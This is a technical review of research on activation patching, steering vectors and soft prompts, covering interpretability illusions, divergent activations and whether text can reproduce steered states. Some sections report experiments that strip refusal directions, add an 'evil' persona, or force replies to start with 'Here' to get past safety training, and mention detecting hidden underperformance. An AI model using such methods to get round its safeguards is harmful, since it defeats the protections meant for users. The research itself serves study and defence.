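Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for the base prompt and 1 for the source prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Patching the source prompt's value into the base prompt along either direction alone doesn't change the output.

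Suppose we now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v and the base (−1, 0) has −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying it by v gives (1, 1), and adding that to the base gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value that no prompt produces. If later layers produce the source's answer because of that value, the experiment appears to succeed. Someone who looked only at the answer would conclude that the model stores the information along the diagonal, although it does not normally use that direction.

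Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to predict the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

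The team ran Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds v by gradient descent, once inside that feed-forward part and once in the residual stream after layer 8. Each time, they looked for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

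| Patch | Reduction in the right name's lead | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward part, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

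The feed-forward part shrinks 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Removing the trained direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, though it should have made little difference if the direction carried a signal that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so such directions don't depend on anything the layer has learned. In the residual stream, removing the component that can't affect anything later changed little, but they had to approximate that component.

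### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions also classifies genuine directions as illusions.

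Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, so the signal's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of this direction, which has no effect on the output, leaves a shorter direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should change the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the shorter direction changes it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change.

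This result depends on the length of the direction. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Once rescaled, it gives an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. This doesn't show that the test works, though, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the output, and the network can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones. GPT-2's feed-forward part has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

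Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. They consider a patch that changes 4.2% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the right name's lead can shrink by half without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer. The measurements aren't in dispute, since Wu and colleagues' own run of DAS changed about 70% of answers when patching the residual stream and 4% when patching the feed-forward part.

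The two teams also disagree about factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply return the source's answer and is unlikely to work for other facts.

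Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on how one divides up the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They also consider that the feed-forward part may contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Even then, the patch would change one signal without the other and create a state that ordinary prompts don't, which matters more for judging inserted vectors than whether the direction is called an illusion.

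An input embedding sets the entire residual stream at its position, so it doesn't combine part of one activation with part of another. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to illusions, because no earlier signal at that position can bypass them. But a soft prompt can still have an unusual value along a direction that hardly varies in text. Like DAS, soft prompt training searches for whatever produces the desired output, and it doesn't reward producing that output through the model's usual computation.

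### Harmless and harmful divergence

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat patching along dormant directions as one case of a wider problem, in which interventions produce "divergent" activations that fall outside the distribution of natural activations. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues, so the two sides are closer than the argument over "illusions" suggests.

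It is hard to alter activations without making them diverge from natural ones. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind eventually produces points outside almost any shape, except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than the natural baseline: adding a difference of averages, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and a variant of DAS.

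Some of this divergence is harmless. If ψ is the rest of the network, adding a vector v doesn't change the output as long as ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every activation x of interest. In the toy network, patching the third value from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state, because the first and third values are always equal, but nothing reads the first value, so the mismatch doesn't affect the output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a signal, an unusual size is harmless. Grant and colleagues stress that harmlessness depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the output may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

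Divergence is harmful, in their account, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural activations leave inactive in that context. In their example, a network has three units that output zero for negative inputs, and it outputs A if the units' total is positive. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the last two, and the result is never positive for these four activations.

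The usual steering vector, the average A activation minus the average B activation, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's input is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two units output zero. The network answers A, as intended, but entirely through a unit that no natural A activation turns on.

A hidden pathway may also cause errors that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. The steered activation still leads to A when this signal is weak, but leads to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. Natural activations never lead to C while the signal is below 1. An inserted vector could likewise work in every prompt an experimenter tries and fail in a slightly different one. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts.

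To check for hidden pathways, they move the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The third unit then becomes inactive and the answer A disappears. This doesn't prove that the answer came from a hidden pathway, because the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A. The second B activation, which produces A through a unit that natural A activations do use, also stops producing A when it is moved in the same way.

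As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when training an intervention. It pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with only a version of the penalty gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training, at about the same accuracy. The resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes absent from training. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty only lowers the risk of hidden pathways. One reason, as the midpoint example shows, is that a network may not process an average of natural activations as it would a natural activation.

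### Distance and cosine similarity

An inserted activation's distance from natural ones is the simplest measure of how abnormal it is, but it can be misleading, as the toy network shows. The network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x). The genuine patch produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state, while the illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 away. The illusory patch therefore looks more natural, because plain distance gives the same weight to a change that no later computation uses and a change that determines the output.

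The distance between two activations is more informative when compared with natural variation than on its own. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They steered the activation at the line break after the model's answer to change its stated confidence. They then compared the similarity between each steered activation and its original with the similarity between natural activations at that position in different trials.

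At layer 25, 90% of natural pairs at this position had a cosine between 0.998 and 1.000. Steering gave 0.999 at strength 2, but 0.992 and 0.994 at strength 5. The strength 5 values are below the natural range, although Kumaran and colleagues describe all their interventions as "well within" it. The lengths did stay within their natural range. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of 7.3 degrees, twice the 3.6 degrees at the edge of the natural range. Natural cosines are probably so high because the same token in the same prompt template produces much the same activation whatever the question.

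Even a cosine inside the natural range gives little information about the direction in which two activations differ. An intervention may move an activation by 3 degrees along a dormant direction and still pass the check, just as two natural activations may differ by 3 degrees because the questions differ. Later layers can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so changes of the same size may have different effects.

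In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages over 100 other trials, and the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Yet at layer 25, the activation at the line break had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. Low confidence may be a sensible response to an unreadable answer, so the drop doesn't prove abnormal processing. But the experiment does show that activations can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when they differ in a way that greatly affects the output.

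Dividing the distance in each direction by how much natural activations vary in that direction would improve the gauge, because a push along a dormant direction would then stand out. But the harmless mismatch in (1, 0, 5) would stand out too, and synthetic activations with realistic averages and correlations would still pass, even though their norms grow differently from those of natural activations.

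Kumaran and colleagues' swap experiment avoids much of this difficulty. They copied the activation at the line break from one question to another, so each inserted activation was one the model had produced at that position, and only its combination with the surrounding text was new. Activations from low-confidence answers lowered the stated confidence and those from high-confidence answers raised it, beyond the disruption caused by swaps between answers of equal confidence.

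### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error offers a different gauge. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine it with a measure of how unusual the active features are:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, s is the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature was active in training. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of zero.

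Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in layer 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words in exam questions cut accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose with the typo rate. They also report that successful jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety training, register as unusual.

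All these inputs were text, so the activations were natural. The experiments show that an autoencoder can detect unfamiliar input, but a high reconstruction error doesn't show that no text could produce the activation. It also doesn't show that the model processes the activation abnormally, since the error may lie in directions that later layers ignore. Squared error also rises with the length of the vector, as in the studies of images.

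A low score is even weaker evidence, because the formula scores each feature separately and so misses unnatural combinations of common features. Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations from an autoencoder's features, and even the carefully matched ones had weaker plateaus than natural activations. An error very close to zero may be a warning sign, because natural activations usually leave some error.

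The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) reports Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with their autoencoder reconstructions harms a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the reconstructions shifted the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much. Later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the gap disappears with a different random baseline. The original gap may therefore be due as much to how well models tolerate uniform random noise as to the autoencoders, but in either case errors of equal size can have very different effects.

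An autoencoder's features are less reliable than its reconstruction error. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss can settle long before the features become reproducible. In one small model, the loss levelled off within 20 passes through the training data, while the match between features from separate training runs kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. So a low error doesn't guarantee that another autoencoder would find the same features in an inserted vector. The evidence from a very high error, such as the one measured for the prepended "Be concise." vectors, doesn't depend on interpreting individual features.

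### Checking the route itself

Distance and reconstruction error describe an activation but don't show what later layers do with it. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues also found that the heads known to signal the repeated name's position write to it. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the heads that read this signal, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So the heads that write to and read from this direction matched those the model uses for text.

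A similar test could compare a soft prompt with the written instruction it imitates. An experimenter would disable the attention heads or feed-forward units that the instruction depends on and see whether the soft prompt loses its effect too. If the soft prompt kept working, it would probably be using a different computation, though models also have backup components that take over when others fail. The experimenter would also need to run the test on the written instruction to measure how much of the effect those backups can restore.

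## Whether any text could produce the same internal state

An inserted vector may put a model into a state that ordinary text rarely causes. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu make the stronger claim that no text produces the states that result from steering. Their proof concerns exact equality, so some prompt might still produce a nearly identical activation, or a very different one that leads to the same behaviour. These possibilities need separate evidence.

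### Finitely many prompts in a continuous space

Llama 3's vocabulary allows 128,256 prompts of one token, about 16 billion of two tokens, and so on up to the longest prompt the model accepts. The total is finite, and each prompt produces one activation at its last position in a given layer. Activations are points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a finite set of points takes up no volume. A point drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of matching an activation that a prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes".

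This argument treats activations as exact real numbers. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, only 2^65,536 activations are possible, which is fewer than the number of possible prompts of 3,863 tokens. Some long prompts must then share an activation, and counting alone no longer guarantees any holes. Holes almost certainly still exist, because studies of real models have found that the activations text causes gather in a small part of the space. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out rounding effects.

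Counting also can't show whether any text could produce the state that results from adding a vector computed from the model itself. Suppose the steering vector is the activation for prompt A minus the activation for prompt B. Adding it to B's activation gives exactly A's activation, which text can produce. Ruling out such coincidences for realistic steering vectors requires a result about how activations depend on the model's weights.

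### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) contains a proof that untrained transformers almost surely give different prompts different internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues extend this property, called injectivity, to trained models and to the activation at the last position alone. For two different prompts s and s′, they define

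h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the model's weights and r is the final activation at the last position. The two activations coincide only where h is zero.

The function h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights with h above zero therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can be chosen so that the layers add nothing and the two different embeddings pass straight through. If the prompts differ only earlier, the weights can be chosen so that an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights then have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same internal state. Since there are only finitely many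 pairs of prompts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps, because each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map of the weights. Such a map can stretch and bend regions of weight space but almost never flattens them to zero volume.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and training step sizes between 0 and 1. One can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that prompts differing only in those tokens produce the same internal state.

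Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, all above the collision threshold of 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. These tests covered a tiny share of possible prompts.

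### Three kinds of steering vector

Mishra and colleagues adapt this proof by asking when a steered activation for one prompt equals the natural activation for another. The distance between the two is again a real-analytic function, so they need only one case in which it isn't zero. They prove three results:

- **Random vectors.** If the weights and the steering vector both come from continuous distributions, a steered activation has zero probability of matching any prompt's activation.
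- **Difference-of-means vectors.** The same holds for a vector computed as the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over another. Each set must contain at least two prompts, which excludes the example of A and B.
- **Adversarial vectors.** Someone can choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but adding the same vector at the next position almost surely fails to match there. Both positions would match only if the two prompts' activations differed by exactly the same amount at each.

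The result for difference-of-means vectors also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of either set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions, but prompts for chat models normally start with the same marker and end with the same template. The proof looks repairable, because if every prompt in both sets ends in the same token, that token's contributions to the two averages cancel and the simplest case of the proof still works.

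The adversarial result depends on using the same vector at every position. Copying another prompt's activations position by position, as ordinary activation patching does, would match them exactly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of steering that applies a different intervention at each token. Its method varies the steering strength from token to token and tries to minimise the difference between the steered activations and those a written prompt causes.

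### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues then used SipIt to look for matching prompts. This algorithm, from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, averaging 28 seconds each. It also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at a position.

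The steering test used Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, all small chat models. Mishra and colleagues removed the models' refusal direction on ten harmful requests and added a direction for an "evil" persona on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations, where the distance to the closest token's activation was near zero. For steered activations that distance was large, so SipIt failed at the first token in every case.

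That failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary unsuccessful search, because checking every token in the vocabulary covers all the possibilities at the first position. No prompt could therefore produce the whole steered sequence from its start. A longer prompt could still produce the same activations at later positions, which this test doesn't cover.

When Mishra and colleagues accepted the closest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. Steering had moved the activations away from the original ones without bringing them closer to those of other tokens at the same position.

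To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples before each harmful request, each consisting of another harmful request and a steered model's answer to it. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing. Yet its activations on the request and answer were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. The distance did not shrink in the other models either, though it rose less.

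This suggests that the examples and the steering overcome refusal in different ways, but total distance is a crude measure. Dozens of examples change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, and these changes could hide a shift in the steering direction. Measuring the shift along that direction would separate it from the unrelated changes. The success rate also overstates compliance, because it counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase. For example, after 64 examples, Llama answered a request for a hacking program with "a social media program to promote a secure network".

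### What input vectors can reach

Text can produce an input vector only if that vector is a row of the embedding table (plus a position vector in some models), so no text can exactly reproduce an off-manifold input embedding. The more interesting question is how such embeddings can affect later layers.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that, with a free choice of input embeddings, a transformer that normalises before each part can reach any final activations whatsoever. Each part computes y = x + f(norm(x)). Normalisation limits the length of what f receives, so the length of what f adds can't exceed some number M. To reach a chosen y, one needs an x that satisfies

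x = y − f(norm(x))

The right-hand side maps a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point fixed, and that point is the required x. Repeating this backwards through the layers gives a set of input embeddings.

The same reasoning applies to a middle layer. For every set of steered activations there, some sequence of input embeddings produces it exactly, even though no prompt does. Mishra and colleagues therefore say that their claim doesn't extend to soft tokens. But the required embeddings may lie well outside the token region, and the proof gives no efficient way to find them.

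As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which is too recent to be in the model's training data. They note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to prompts, because a user can supply only tokens and the model then continues from its own output.

### Exact matches and near matches

The theorem alone gives no reason to expect different behaviour. Even a negligible change makes two internal states unequal, and within an activation plateau, much larger changes can have little effect on the model's output.

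Counting also cannot rule out a near match. In 4,096 dimensions, roughly 1 in 2^2,600 directions lies within 40 degrees of a given one. There are about 2^2,630 prompts of 155 tokens, so if their activations were spread evenly, they could come within 40 degrees of nearly every direction. Real activations are far from evenly spread, so many directions probably have no activation that close. Finding out which ones do requires measurement, and Mishra and colleagues leave measuring how close steered activations are to natural ones for future work.

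In the SipIt results, steered activations stayed far from every candidate token. This is useful initial evidence, but distance alone doesn't show whether later layers would treat the activations differently.

### Text that produces the same behaviour

Reproducing a behaviour is much easier than reproducing an internal state, because many different activations lead to the same output. Mishra and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B copy out a steered answer word for word, but the activations at the copied tokens still didn't match the steered ones.

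The question also becomes trivial if a prompt can contain the desired text and ask the model to repeat it, since this can make almost any output text-reachable. An automatic prompt optimiser that Mishra and colleagues tried moved towards this solution by quoting the start of the steered answer, but the model still refused. A meaningful search has to exclude such prompts or limit their length.

A more informative test forced the model to begin its answers to 572 harmful requests with the token "Here". The table shows the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase.

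| Model | No intervention | Answer starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the first three models, the ordinary token "Here" had much of the same effect as steering. In the last model, which was trained against harmful changes to its activations, the token had no effect but steering still worked. Other text might still work on that model, since "Here" is only one attempt.

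Mishra and colleagues also tried to reproduce steered answers with up to 15 trained soft tokens and failed. The failure must be due more to the training procedure than to a limit on what vectors can do, since Kuratov and colleagues made Llama 3.2 1B output 7,168 chosen tokens with 16 vectors. The real tokens nearest to one of the failed soft prompts were a few Czech word fragments, which had no effect on the refusal.

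### Evil twins

The garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues call evil twins are the clearest evidence that very different inputs can have similar effects. To find one, they start from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, use gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, and keep the swap that makes the documents generated from the original prompt most likely. Across 100 prompts, the evil twin came closer to the original's behaviour than GPT-4's guess did in 92% of cases.

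The match is approximate. Melamed and colleagues estimate the divergence as the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) over documents d, where p* is the original prompt and p its twin. A divergence of 4.4, as for the question about star formation, means that a typical document is about 80 times as likely after the original prompt as after the twin. For a 100-token document, that would be a difference of only about 4.5% per token. The search failed for some prompts, such as "I started eating healthier.", whose best twin still had a divergence of 17.7.

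Many twins keep recognisable words from the original, such as "aerate soil", but their apparently meaningless tokens also affect the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with an "unknown" marker, the output generally changed more for twins than for ordinary prompts. Shuffling the tokens had less effect on twins than on the originals in Pythia models, but often more in Mistral 7B.

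A twin and its original are both text, but the injectivity result implies that they almost surely cause different activations. A difference in internal state therefore doesn't show that no text could produce the same behaviour. Melamed and colleagues did not measure activations, so it is unknown whether the later layers bring their activations for the two prompts close together or produce similar answers through different computations.

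An appendix repeats the experiment with soft prompts in Pythia 1.4B. The soft prompt's divergence from the original prompt shrank towards zero as the number of training documents grew. The token search in the same model left an average divergence of 18.2 over 100 other prompts. Continuous vectors seem to imitate a prompt more closely than substitute tokens do, but the soft prompt result comes from only one prompt, and a better token search might narrow the gap.

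### Replacing soft prompts with text

For off-manifold vectors, the search has to go from a trained vector to text with the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues found such text for most of their new words in the model's own descriptions, which reproduced the trained behaviour.

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* tries to find text that can replace a soft prompt for a whole task. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read a soft prompt of 20 vectors and write an instruction. They used 539 general language tasks for training and 96 for validation, each with a soft prompt and a human-written description. The trained model's instructions, when used as prompts, kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

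Text might still be able to reproduce the other 68%. The translator had few training examples, and it learned to imitate the human descriptions rather than to find the words that best reproduce a soft prompt's effect. Those descriptions might not perform as well as a soft prompt tuned on hundreds of examples, so their score is the natural benchmark for the translator.

Melamed and colleagues' search could give a more direct answer, because it needs only documents and a way to calculate their likelihood. One could sample documents from a soft prompt and search for tokens that make them equally likely. Finding such tokens would prove that text can produce the behaviour. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence that text can't, since the search sometimes fails even when the target prompt is an ordinary sentence.

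## What behaviour elicited by such vectors shows about a model

A soft prompt can make a model pass a test that it fails when asked in words. This result can support four claims, which need increasingly strong evidence: that some vectors produce the behaviour, that some text would also produce it, that the model had the ability before someone optimised the prompt, and that the model would use the ability unprompted. Finding such text would show that the behaviour doesn't depend on off-manifold vectors, but it wouldn't establish the last two claims.

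| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The weights and the vector together produce the behaviour. | The model shows it on new inputs while writing freely. |
| The weights already held the ability or knowledge. | Equally well-trained vectors can't produce it in a model that lacks the ability. |
| Some text would bring the behaviour out. | Someone finds such a text, and it doesn't contain the answers. |
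| The model would show the behaviour in ordinary use. | It appears in replies to the kinds of prompt that people really send. |

A text prompt that elicits an ability doesn't prove that the weights held it, because the prompt can supply the ability too. For example, a prompt can state the rules of an unfamiliar game. In the extreme case, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function if the right prompt supplies the program.

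### Counting the vectors a behaviour needs

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by the number of trained vectors it takes to produce it. Each vector adds conditions that narrow down what the model does, so a behaviour that comes naturally to the model should need few. For a model M, a set of task data D and a loss threshold T, the conditional distance is

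C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss after training n vectors. The tasks had no obvious threshold, so Nordby mostly looked for saturation, the point at which more vectors stop reducing the loss noticeably. The table gives losses for Pythia 410M, except for chess, which used Pythia 160M.

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
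| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a small board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

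Repetition is clearly easy to elicit from this model. Ordinary prediction didn't improve at all, as expected, since the model had already trained on that task and text. Nordby suggests that a real improvement in ordinary prediction would be a warning sign, because it could mean the model predicts less well than it can.

The loss can fall without an ability appearing. On the skipping task, the predicted tokens showed no obvious pattern, and Nordby suspects that the vectors only pushed the model towards common tokens. In chess, the loss kept falling, reaching 0.910 with 1,024 vectors, but the model still struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby thinks the model had little hidden chess skill, and that the vectors adapted parts of unrelated mechanisms in the model to imitate surface features such as the notation.

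The pathfinding result is harder to interpret. A model that chose evenly among the four compass letters used in the answers would have a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so much of the drop from 3.69 to 1.08 could come from learning the format. The further drop to 0.544 raises the typical probability of the right token from 34% to 58%, and might come from using the board or from learning which moves tend to follow one another. For pathfinding and chess, Nordby also trained small networks that produced the vectors from extra information, such as the number of wasted moves or the players' ratings.

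The number of vectors is a rough measure of distance. A single vector can make a model output more than a thousand tokens of text, so even a few vectors may contribute a lot. Vectors also have more dimensions in larger models (512 in Pythia 70M and 1,024 in Pythia 410M), which complicates comparisons between model sizes. The number also depends on the search, and a better search might reach the same loss with fewer vectors. On the board task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, probably because most runs stopped before training had finished.

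### The case that vectors find existing skills

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that vectors placed before a text can bring out skills a model already has but may not be able to teach it new ones. They studied prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at the start of every layer, not only at the input. Any soft prompt corresponds to some prefix of this kind, so the limits of prefix-tuning also apply to soft prompts.

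Their argument starts from the softmax. Suppose position i gives content position j the attention weight A_ij, and a prefix vector s then takes a share a_i of the attention. The new weight is

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

If three words had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, their weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The word that had twice the weight of another still does. With t_i as the attention output before the change, the new output is

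t′_i = a_i W_V s + (1 − a_i) t_i

The prefix shrinks the original attention output and adds a vector in the fixed direction W_V s. Changing the model's weights, by contrast, can make a position attend to different words.

To test the consequences, Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with a single attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After they fine-tuned all its weights, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to small numbers first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

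Another small model had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. With no indication of which task to do, it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and that the prefix determines which one the feed-forward part outputs.

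Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a combination the model had not been trained on. Accuracy was 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which needs a different skill.

By this account, successful attacks on safety training expose skills that the training had masked but not removed.

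The restriction on attention holds exactly only within one layer, because the prefix changes the activations that reach the next layer and so can change attention between content positions there. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect influence is still more limited than changing the weights, but they say it is an open question how far the limits found in toy models apply to large ones.

### The case that vectors supply the skill

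Petrov and colleagues also built a transformer in which one vector supplies everything. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the desired reply to token k is m(k), the vector is

s = (m(1)/V, m(2)/V, …, m(V)/V)

The transformer looks up entry k and outputs the corresponding token, so it can reproduce any table of replies. Its attention can stay the same for every table, so the restriction on relative attention doesn't stop it. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, later used the same idea to prove that prefixing a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. These results require suitable weights, which ordinary training may never produce.

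Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They considered a network with one attention layer and random weights, and proved that a soft prompt can almost surely make it approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly. In their construction, each vector encodes an example, consisting of an input x_i and the right output y_i. For a new input x, attention then computes approximately

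f(x) ≈ Σ y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²)

This is an average of the stored outputs that gives the most weight to the examples nearest x, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The network has learned nothing, so any information about the function in its output comes from the vectors.

A closer approximation requires a longer prompt. For fairly smooth functions whose inputs vary in two dimensions, Hsu and Lai's error bound halves when the number of vectors quadruples. With ten dimensions, halving it takes 64 times as many vectors. The result applies to one continuous input and a network without feed-forward parts. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), nobody had yet explored how well prompting approximates discrete functions, the kind that map text to text.

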